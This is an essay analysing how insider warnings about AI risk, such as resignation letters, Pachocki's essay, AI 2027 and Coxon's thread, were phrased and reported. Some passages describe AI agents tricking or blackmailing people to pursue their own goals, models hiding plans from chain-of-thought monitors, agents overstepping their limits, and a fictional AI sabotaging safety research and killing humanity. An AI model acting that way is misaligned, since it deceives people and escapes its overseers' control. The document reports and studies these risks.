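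The following day Sam Altman made his concession about departing employees' vested equity. It concerned the company's exit agreements and didn't address Leike's charge about its priorities, so it is hard to count as a success for his thread.

### Sharma's letter, in order

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. On 9 February 2026 he announced that he was leaving and posted on X the letter he had shared with his colleagues.

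Sharma's letter starts with praise for Anthropic and a list of his work there. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quotes the list, which is by far the letter's most specific part. He studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. He developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into use, and he wrote one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. His final project was on how AI assistants could "distort our humanity".

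The warning comes next. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* summarises the rest of the letter with little patience. "The world is in peril," Sharma wrote, from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI and bioweapons were only part. He said humanity's wisdom would have to grow as fast as its power, and that he had often seen how hard people find it to live by their values, in himself, at Anthropic and in society at large. He then quoted a Zen saying, said he hoped to take a poetry degree and practise "courageous speech", and ended with a poem by William Stafford. The letter has four footnotes. In a separate post he said he was moving back to Britain to become "invisible for a period of time".

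Reporters quoted "the world is in peril" correctly, but the phrase is misleading on its own. Readers naturally assume that the head of safeguards at an AI company means peril from AI, but he says otherwise in his next sentence. Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, also used the phrase in the headline, but fairly summarised his concerns as "global crises and organizational pressures". Business Today (2026) gave more room to the sentence about wisdom, which is closer to the letter's main idea but, with 27 words and two subordinate clauses, was too long and complex for a headline.

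Sharma's letter has less substance as a call to action than Hinton's interviews. Sharma writes that wisdom "must grow" but doesn't mention who should make it grow or how, and the only plans in the letter are his own.

### The mockery, and a footnote that went wrong

PC Gamer called Sharma's resignation letter "one of the wackiest letters you'll ever read", and its writer suggested, for the first time in their life, that someone should have used ChatGPT instead. The article also quoted two jokes from X. One user said the letter had "main character energy (and footnotes)" and noted that one sentence is enough to quit. Another, Michal Podlewski, called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre" and predicted a "Best Of" anthology by the end of the year, with Leike among the contributors.

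The genre joke reflects a real problem for later resigners, since readers who recognise the form may judge the performance instead of reading for information. Landymore went further and argued that such resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, or for a start-up they are about to join. That fits Sharma badly, since he was thinking of a poetry degree, and Landymore half admitted that any angle Sharma had didn't seem related to the AI industry.

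One footnote hurt Sharma's letter more than the poem did. To explain the interconnected crises, Sharma noted that some people call them a "poly-crisis" and cited a book whose subtitle mentions "CosmoErotic Humanism". Gizmodo's reporter looked up the book and spent about a third of the article on it, compared with one sentence on the defences against bioterrorism. The article reported that the book's listed author is a pseudonym for several writers, one of whom faces accusations of sexual assault. Sharma presumably wanted to show that he hadn't made the idea up, but his letter had so little detail that the citation was one of the few things a journalist could investigate.

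### A charge and a hint

Leike and Sharma made similar complaints about their employers. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to products. Sharma wrote that at Anthropic "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say what the pressures were, what mattered most, or whether anyone had set it aside.

The difference shows in how reporters worded their stories. They could quote Leike, but they had to interpret Sharma. PC Gamer found an "implication" that Anthropic was straying from its principles to compete, Gizmodo thought he "seemed to suggest" something similar, Landymore detected hints of internal tension, and The American Bazaar wrote that he had "insinuated" a gap between what the company said and did. LBC gave the pressures as his reason for leaving. Sharma's letter is less direct, and in it he blames himself and the rest of society in the same sentence. The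 reporters may have read him correctly, but they supplied the accusation themselves, and Anthropic could have truthfully answered that Sharma had never made it.

People can also check a specific charge. According to *The Safety Exodus*, a blog post by Agatha (2026), OpenAI promised Leike's team 20 percent of its computing power, but the team never got it. A board member, journalist or senator could ask for those figures, but no figures would show whether the world's wisdom is keeping up with its power. Leike was also describing something he had seen at work, so readers could believe him without accepting a forecast.

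Still, "shiny products" is less concrete than its reputation suggests. The line doesn't identify a specific product, a skipped test or a date. It assigns blame and offers an image, and the image may do more than the evidence to explain why the line has lasted. Experiments on memorable phrasing can help answer that question. Lichtenberg was still quoting the line in September 2026, but that shows only that journalists can find it, since they can look up quotations that ordinary readers would have to remember.

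Being specific also narrowed Leike's warning. Better managers could fix OpenAI's culture, or researchers could move to a more careful company. But his underlying worry was that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and a better culture at one company wouldn't solve that. Sharma's lament at least didn't suggest that the problem was confined to one company.

### The case for Sharma's manner

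Sharma wrote his letter first for colleagues, who knew what the pressures were and didn't need him to list them. A farewell to friends can reasonably include gratitude, a favourite poem and some self-doubt. These seem strange when the letter is read as a press release, although he did choose to post it.

Sharma may also have meant what he wrote. If he believed that the danger came from many crises at once, and from a general failure to live by one's values, a sharp accusation against Anthropic would have drawn more attention but misrepresented his view. He included himself in the criticism, which people trying to clear themselves of blame seldom do. LBC mentions that he had already published a book of poetry, so he didn't take it up for his resignation.

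Another defence of Sharma is that he knew more than he could reveal. *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* argues that he had seen an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations, and that a confidentiality agreement forced him to hint. Insiders do face such agreements, but the article has no evidence that he saw the model, and by its own timeline Anthropic began using it internally two weeks after he resigned. The theory also fits poorly with his letter, in which he wrote of dangers that are "not just from AI". A sympathetic reader can read almost anything into a vague warning, including a model the writer may never have seen.

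So the style of his letter is easier to defend as honest self-expression than as a warning. He said what he felt and left on good terms, but he made it very hard for strangers to understand a particular danger or do something about it.

### Who saw the posts

The published view counts conflict, so they don't show whether Leike's charge reached more people than Sharma's lament. The figure for Leike is 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg gives Sharma roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, and The American Bazaar reported early on that his post had been viewed "over a million times", but Agatha gives 14 million views in two days. *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* mentions 15 million, but for a thread in which Sharma answered a question with a cartoon, and gives 790,000 for his post about becoming invisible.

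Lichtenberg is the best of these sources, as a named Fortune journalist whose editor checked the article. Neither blog gives a source for its number, and Agatha's narrator claims to be an AI. But Lichtenberg's article misdates Hinton's odds, and according to a note at the end, Fortune's journalists used generative AI for research. "At least a million" is the safest figure for Sharma.

View counts on X keep rising, so an early count of one million and a later one of 14 million could both be right. But Lichtenberg and Agatha both describe the first two days, so this can't explain why their figures differ. All the figures count displays on a screen, not people, although *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* refers to fifteen million "people". Leike's figure is even harder to compare, because each post in a thread has its own counter and Lichtenberg doesn't specify which post or what period the 6.1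 million covers. It could include views from people who looked the thread up over the next two years. Hinton has no equivalent number because he gave his warning through newspapers and television.

The uncertainty about view counts makes it hard to draw a lesson about wording. By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's plain accusation got about six times as many views as Sharma's letter, which reporters mocked for its vagueness. By Agatha's figures, the letter got more than twice as many views as the accusation. Both posts got far fewer views than Coxon's thread of September 2026.

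## Long essays and dated forecasts

Hinton, Leike and Sharma left much of the explaining to reporters. Other insiders have written thousands of words on what they fear and why they expect it, and some have predicted a year for it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his warning, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September 2026 and kept his job. He argued in about 3,000 words that AI is getting smarter faster than anyone is learning to make it safe, and that the companies building it should be ready to slow down.

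### Where Pachocki put his warnings

He began by recalling how, in mid-2023, a research project convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, taking in the idea that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves and wondering "how to alert people to the significance of this". The lede is 41 words long, mentions a project called "RLSlow" and gives no hint of danger. The call for "extreme caution" comes in the fourth paragraph, about 250 words in.

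| Part of the essay | Words (roughly) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, without a heading | 300 | The memory, recent progress, the first warning |
| "Intellect we don't fully understand" | 500 | Technical: more computing power gives smarter systems that their makers can't fully explain |
| "Teaching machines to love" | 700 | Technical: two ways to train AI to behave well, and how each fails |
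| "Monitoring generalization" | 450 | Technical: why reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable |
| "Scalable defense" | 300 | Warnings about hacking, blackmail and pathogens, and the case for building smarter AI anyway |
| "Pacing RSI" (recursive self-improvement) | 350 | Requests: mandatory safety standards and coordinated slowdowns |
| "What is next?" | 350 | Reassurance about AI's benefits, then the verdict |

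Pachocki never uses the words "extinction", "kill" or "catastrophe" in the essay. He gives no probability, and the closest he comes to a date is "the next few years". The outcome he names is loss of control, though he usually phrases it positively, as a wish to leave "the future in humanity's hands". His most frightening passage comes about 2,000 words in, where he predicts that some AI agents will pursue their own objectives and get people to work with them by "bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them".

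It's unclear from the essay whether he left out extinction because he thinks losing control is more likely, or because a company officer has to be careful what he says. Either way, readers who find talk of extinction ridiculous have no obvious reason to stop reading, and those who already fear it will still recognise the subject.

*Pacing the Frontier* opens with AI's benefits, whereas Pachocki saves most of his reassurance for the last section. There he describes new therapies, material abundance and the health information in ChatGPT that his family has found useful. He offers smaller reassurances earlier, such as his view that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

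In his firmest sentence, which opens the final paragraph, he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That is a strong statement from OpenAI's head of research, but it is more hedged than it seems. He begins with "Currently I believe", and "for much longer" allows every lab, including his own, to continue at full speed for now. The warning also covers only scaling "at maximum speed", so it would no longer apply to a company that slowed down slightly.

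The requests are clearer. He wants companies to slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, and he wants the standards to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He ends by asking governments to make international coordination "a top priority", which is close to the "global priority" of the 2023 statement. By that point he has specified who might do what, which the 2023 statement does not do.

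### Which lines the press took

Reporters did read to the end. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, quoted the verdict in full on the day it appeared. But the headline above the article, "OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed", left out "for much longer", which turned a warning about the near future into a demand to slow down today.

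*No one is prepared for the consequences* (Cawley, 2026) takes its headline from Pachocki's fourth paragraph instead. Pachocki wrote that he was "concerned" that nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. The headline omits both "concerned" and the rise, so it reads as a flat statement about consequences that are already on their way.

The first quotation in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) is Pachocki's remark that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". In the essay, this remark comes at the end of an argument for continuing to train much smarter models, because people will need them to defend against other AI. The blogger Willison quoted the remark with that argument before it. His excerpt is more faithful to the essay because Pachocki sounds torn about the race, whereas in Axios he sounds opposed to it.

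The essay's title also influenced its coverage. "Alien" appears only once in the body of the essay, in the second-last paragraph, but 凤凰网 used it in the headline *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), roughly "We have already made an alien mind, and all humanity must brake". The Chinese article also dwells on the night in 2023, and moves it to an "empty" office. More seriously, it describes an act of restraint, in which OpenAI shelved a leap in mathematics to save computing power for alignment research. Pachocki's own sentence was partly about hurrying, since he wrote only that OpenAI doesn't prioritise mathematics because it feels urgency about recursive self-improvement as well as alignment.

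Other outlets summarised rather than quoted. SiliconANGLE ran *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026), and Outlook Business began with AI advancing faster than the safeguards needed to control it. None of these headlines used the line about blackmail.

Three outlets quoted the same sentence from Leike's thread. They quoted different sentences from Pachocki's essay, but most readers would have come away with the same message, that a senior person at OpenAI thinks AI should slow down. He had made that point, or one close to it, in three places. Readers who saw only the beginning of the essay could have missed it. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, reproduced the first four paragraphs and a link. Those paragraphs include "extreme caution" and a mention of "broader interventions", but no verdict and no appeal for slowdowns across the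 industry.

OpenAI, Pachocki's employer, also gave reporters a competing story that day. In a second post, it reported that its research organisation now used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Constantin opened with that figure and remarked that the case for a slowdown "arrived with the numbers against it". The second post also gave a date, March 2028, by which OpenAI hoped to have an automated AI researcher.

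Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, made a more substantial criticism, that the essay's argument is circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. This is a little unfair, because Pachocki writes that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and recommends both steering AI research towards safety and slowing it down. But he doesn't explain how a lab should choose when the two conflict, though he had room to in 3,000 words. Kahn's summary also mentions risks from robots in warehouses and factories, which aren't in the essay. Pachocki's point was that AI can affect much of the world "even without a physical body".

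### Amodei's 20,000 words

In January, Anthropic's chief executive had written an essay nearly seven times as long. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five risks to civilisation and proposes countermeasures. It takes well over an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

Amodei was readier than Pachocki to name a year. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate. The image works well because it turns a claim about software into a question about foreign policy that anyone can think about. But the year was part of a hypothetical. When Amodei gave his own estimate, he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out", and that the timing deserved a separate essay.

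Someone quoting the essay can easily leave out that second half. Lockwood's notes include several passages from the essay, among them the claim that AI may be "only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously, where the only hedge is the word "may".

Kahn (2026) treated the length of Amodei's essay as news and put it in the headline, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Kahn quoted the warning that AI will "test who we are as a species". That is milder than "risk of extinction", since people can pass a test, and it doesn't identify any of the essay's five risks. Kahn recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, whereas the 22-word statement Amodei signed in 2023 proposed no specific remedies.

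### A date in the title and a plot

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from its Superalignment team. It is 165 pages long, but it is best known for calling human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He based that forecast on past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which he assumed would continue. His remedy was very different from Pachocki's. He wanted the United States to secure its labs against spies, stay ahead of China and eventually run the effort as a government project. A near date makes a warning urgent, but people can take it as a reason either to slow down or to speed up.

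*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the near future as a story, month by month. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), it is similar in depth to the earlier "Situational Awareness" and differs mainly in its "extreme concreteness". Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and signed the 2024 whistleblowers' letter. The website daily.dev lists the reading time of *AI 2027* as an hour and 11 minutes.

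The opening of *AI 2027* is surprisingly mild. It predicts that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact "over the next decade", bigger than the Industrial Revolution's. The 2027 date and the deaths come from the plot, which co-author Eli Lifland retold on a podcast about AI safety research, AXRP's *50* (2026). An American company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027. China steals its model, the race tightens, and the AI starts improving itself. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging their safety research. One of them quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the ending where it votes to race, the AI takes over the economy and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, a short slowdown is just enough to prevent this.

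Lifland gave two reasons for writing a scenario: it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to read it all the way through. The blogger Scott Alexander redrafted the text several times to make it more engaging. The attention it got was near the top of what Lifland had expected.

A plot also gives people something to retell. Pachocki's essay has one scene, the night in the office, which 凤凰网 used. *AI 2027* consists almost entirely of scenes, and the date in its title fits easily in a headline.

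But it's hard to express doubt in a story. Each event either happens or doesn't, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent. Lifland accepts this, and recalled giving odds of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the goals the AI ends up with in the story, because any specific guess would have been unlikely.

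Picking the most probable event at every step doesn't solve the problem either, because the resulting story is unrealistically uneventful. Lifland imagined a 3 percent chance each month of something extraordinary. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, so a cautious author would never include such an event, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three.

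Readers are most likely to remember the deaths, but Lifland and his co-authors were far from sure of them. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and recalls that many of the others were near 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. He suspects that keeping people alive would require very little of such an AI. Almost none of this doubt appears in the race ending, where the AI simply kills everyone.

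### What the authors had said about 2027

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was tentative from the start. The introduction called the scenario a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

A forecast's mode, the single most likely year, can be earlier than its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the event has happened. This happens when the forecaster thinks AI could easily take much longer than expected but can't arrive much sooner. So Kokotajlo could, without contradiction, think 2027 was the most likely year for AGI and also think AGI would probably come later. By publication his median was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind the scenario, expected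 the first big milestone, a superhuman programmer, to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

*AI 2027* takes its date from Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The title wasn't changed to *AI 2028* when his median moved because, Lifland explained, shifting the plot by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work. The scenario's length made it convincing, but also made it harder to correct than a short post.

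AI 2027 hedged in several other ways. It had two endings, partly because one alone might have made the team seem too sure. Forecasts ran down the side of the page, and long supplements explained the reasoning. These hedges were all on the website but not in the title, which Lifland later said had drawn more attention to the date than the team anticipated.

### The revised dates

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave "around 2030" as his estimate, with a lot of uncertainty. The team added a note to the scenario's introduction saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median estimates were later. It then released a new forecasting model, and newspapers covered the story in January 2026.

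The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is fairly accurate, but its headline makes the end of the world sound like a scheduled event that has been postponed. The text explains that AI kills humanity in one possible ending, in 2030. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an Inc. magazine article that survives in a blog repost, is less accurate. It begins by claiming that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027, which in the scenario is about when the company builds its superhuman programmer. The article dates human extinction about three years earlier than the scenario does, leaves out the other ending and presents a most likely year as a certainty.

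AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies to press coverage, objecting that some articles implied the forecasters were confident about 2027. Several also compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Some reporters attributed the output of the new model on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the model used Lifland's assumptions by default. That seems to be where the widely reported date of 2034 for superintelligence came from.

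These complaints are mostly fair, but the authors had contributed to the confusion. They admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so a reporter looking for the original forecast would naturally take it from the title. Their forecasts had also moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

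Before Kokotajlo pushed his median estimate back by about three years, he had brought it forward by four decades. By the team's own reconstruction, it was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022. The later change made headlines because by then he had published a forecast with a year in its title. He had also benefited from his earlier dated forecasts. In 2021 he had described what he thought AI would be like up to 2026, and Alexander cited the accuracy of that description when introducing *AI 2027*, while conceding errors such as expecting American limits on chip exports two years later than they came.

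It's hard to say how much credibility the authors lost, because nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after the January articles. The headlines made it easy to dismiss *AI 2027* as another failed prophecy, and some people will have done so without reading it. Lifland, who has a stake in the answer, thinks the attention was mostly positive and that many people rightly concluded that AI "could happen quickly". He was more disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios.

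### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The forecast dates have since moved closer to the original ones. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo brought his median for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 27 November, Patel (2026) introduced a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. By then, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. He put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 percent, compared with Erdil's estimate of around 20 percent.

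Lifland and Kokotajlo have also graded their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. With more data in July, they raised this to about 75 percent, though they called the analysis preliminary. They judged most of their predictions about events to be on pace. They may have graded themselves leniently, but they published their method and reported slower progress than they had predicted.

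So the scenario was too fast, but most other forecasts were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much, and Todd found that readers would have done well to interpret their "six months" as six to 18 months.

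*AI 2027* therefore shouldn't be treated as a failed forecast, since 2027 hasn't begun and its error on pace so far is modest. The claims people fear most are still untested, because a good record on the speed of AI progress doesn't show that an AI would want to kill anyone in 2030. Pachocki's phrase "the next few years" gives no specific date, so he can't be embarrassed by having to push one back, but he also can't gain credibility by getting one right.

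### What the extra words can do

A long text can explain how something would go wrong, as Pachocki's passage on monitoring does. OpenAI rewards a reasoning model for its results and tries not to reward or punish its written thinking, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad plan there. People can then read the thinking and catch the plan. Pachocki explains that this is getting harder because models now mix their thinking with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down.

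A reader who follows that knows what "no lab has solved monitoring" means and can ask sensible questions about it. His account of training helps in the same way. One method rewards good behaviour during tasks, but it is unreliable in situations that training didn't cover. He illustrates this with the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but overstepped their limits in other ways. The other method builds on good behaviour that a model has already picked up from its training data, but under enough pressure to achieve hard goals, the model can learn to reason its way out of that behaviour. Both explanations are too long for a headline, but readers need them to understand what researchers mean when they worry about "alignment".

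A long essay can still rest on evidence that outsiders can't see. Pachocki bases his expectation of recursive self-improvement on "internal results" that he doesn't show. *AI 2027* is easier to check because its supplements set out the reasoning. Critics, including one who writes as titotal, found faults in the timelines model, some of which were later corrected. The 2023 statement included no comparable reasoning to check or correct.

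Long texts also suit the small group of readers who write policy. The AI Futures Project turned its scenario, *AI 2027*, into a war game that begins in April 2027 and has run it more than 30 times, with players who have included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the leading labs. A staffer who has had to decide in the game how the government responds to a stolen model has probably learned more than one who has read that AI is a global priority. The game may not have led any of them to change a law. *AI 2027* calls itself "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gave them no call to action to follow. The project has since published *AI 2040*, and Lifland had said beforehand that its next scenario would show governments acting as the team hopes they will.

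Specific requests are also useful to policymakers because they can embarrass the company behind them. Pachocki's essay asked for outside auditors to enforce mandatory standards. Because it named a policy, Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, could compare that request with OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

"We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two days after the essay appeared, in a remark quoted by Axios, because China wouldn't. He was addressing a much simpler proposal than Pachocki's. Pachocki had not asked for America to stop alone, and he ended the essay with a request for international coordination meant to address this problem, so an official would have to read to the end to answer him properly.

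## Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread of seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His warning was shorter and much blunter than Pachocki's. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage of building a model in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. He was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

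### The seven posts in order

Coxon's opening post has four sentences, 39 words and no hedges. He wrote that he had resigned that day after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Pachocki wrote about 250 words before using the phrase "extreme caution".

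The phrase "gambling with our lives" suits readers who know nothing about AI, because it blames somebody and "our" includes the reader. It is a weaker claim than it seems, since a gambler may win. People also say it of drunk drivers, so someone who read only this post couldn't tell whether Coxon feared a few deaths or everyone's.

Coxon's stated credentials were accurate, but most of his three years at AI labs were at OpenAI, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. The blogger paddo adds in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that he worked on pretraining, not alignment. That makes him a better authority on how fast models are improving than on whether anyone can control them. A former colleague described him to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). The same profile says he came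 across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence, at school. He knew the idea long before he worked at a lab, and it's hard to tell how much of his warning rests on what he saw there.

In the next post, which Kanchwala (2026) reproduces in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon predicted that there would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything", transform any field overnight and get hold of "real power and resources". These are his most sweeping claims, and he wrote "will" rather than "could". As evidence he cited progress that "we have all witnessed". This is an odd choice for an insider, since readers could see that progress without him, but at least they can check it.

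Coxon's most famous sentence is in the third post, where he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Taken literally, this is a report of his colleagues' opinions. An insider is well placed to report them because he has heard his colleagues talk, and anyone who doubts him can ask them. He is not similarly well placed to predict that AI will kill everyone, and doubters could not check that prediction by asking his colleagues.

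Coxon claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all, but he didn't say how many of them do. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks many lab employees have similar views but isn't sure they are a majority. Coxon's next post makes the claim look too broad, because he wrote there that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation. If so, plenty of the people building AI don't hold that belief.

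"This is not a marketing stunt," he continued, anticipating a common suspicion about warnings from AI companies. He wrote that executives and senior researchers play down the danger, choosing their words for the press "to sound sensible", and then tell him privately that they are afraid. If he is right, cautious texts such as *Pacing the Frontier* understate what some of their signers think. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but several colleagues soon said publicly that they shared the fear.

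Coxon ended the post with his own judgement that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". This ranked AI above nuclear war, whereas the 2023 statement had put the two "alongside" each other.

He then explained why people who fear a technology would keep building it. At Anthropic, he wrote, staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and wrote that it "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program employees use at work. The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, claims to have read that sentence twenty times. It deserves the attention because Coxonturned an abstract question about governance, who is entitled to take such a risk, into something any office worker can picture.

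He didn't discuss a remedy until the sixth post. He was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and thought that the summer's security incidents had served as warning shots and that agreements between American labs to pace their work had become more realistic. He added that a solution might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". That goes further than *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The suggestion is tentative, though, and he doesn't seem to have specified who would impose the ban.

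Coxon addressed the last post to researchers at the labs. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". The Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) put this appeal in its opening sentence. The request was sensible for former colleagues, who could act on it. But Coxon asked nothing of people who have never trained a model, although X displayed the thread well over 100 million times, mostly to them.

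### The equity he gave up

Leaving cost Coxon money, he told Axios' *Scoop* in an interview the next day. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any equity vests, and he had resigned two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This answers the marketing charge better than the denial in his thread. Axios points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked at their companies for years and presumably left with vested stock.

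Axios doesn't give a sum, so the size of the sacrifice is hard to judge. Coxon also still owns equity in OpenAI, but his warning doesn't seem intended to help it at the other company's expense, because he accused both of the same thing and a ban on improving models would presumably lower the value of both. Experiments would be needed to show whether audiences put more trust in a speaker who gives something up.

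In the same interview he admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His charge that neither company is acting responsibly probably means that he regards the racing itself as irresponsible, since the charge is otherwise hard to reconcile with this admission.

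### What headline writers did to it

Most headline writers used one of two phrases. "Gambling with our lives" came from a short sentence in which Coxon spoke for himself, so it was easy to quote. "Kill us all" ended a clause about what other people believe, and the first half of that sentence was the obvious part to cut for a headline.

Nolan and The Inquirer both used the gambling line without changing its meaning. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, attributed it to several researchers instead of one and applied it to the industry instead of two companies. Of the writers who used "kill us all", Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, was unusual in keeping the word "believe", though he also changed Coxon from an ordinary researcher to a "top" one. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) and The Citizen's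 *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) left out the colleagues. So did Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, and Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*.

| Source | Line in the headline | Insiders' belief became a flat claim? | Gained "by 2030"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | "Gambling with our lives" | No, different line | No |
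| The Inquirer | "Gambling with our lives" | No, different line | No |
| Chivers | "Gambling with our lives" | No, different line | No |
| Italiano | Both; labs "believe AI can 'Kill Us All'" | No, but "could" became "can" | Yes |
| Kanchwala | "It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade" | Yes | No |
| Open Magazine | "AI could kill us all" | Yes | No, it has no date |
| The Citizen | "Humanity could be extinct by end of decade" | Yes | Only in the summary |
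| Forlini | "AI could kill us all by 2030" | Yes, as Coxon's claim | Yes |
| Chen | "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030" | Yes | Yes, with a percentage |

Changing "the end of the decade" to "by 2030" is more forgivable. Most people would say the decade ends when 2029 does, so the new wording is accurate as well as shorter. But it sounds like a specific date rather than a rough estimate, which also caused trouble for *AI 2027*. Fortune ran Forlini's article under a headline without the year, so the year was evidently unnecessary.

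Chen's headline is the worst of the nine because it attributes to Coxon a claim that nobody had made. Coxon gave no probability in the thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied with his own estimate of more than 10 percent within the next decade, meaning by 2036, and Chen combined that number with Coxon's date. The mistake is easy to make, and paddo, who quotes Hubinger correctly in a blog post, still wrote "this decade" in its summary.

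Editors who dropped "believe" from their headlines have a reasonable defence, because Coxon shares the belief. He told the Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, as Hopkins recounts. According to Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Coxon has also spoken of a strong chance that everyone will die in the immediate future.

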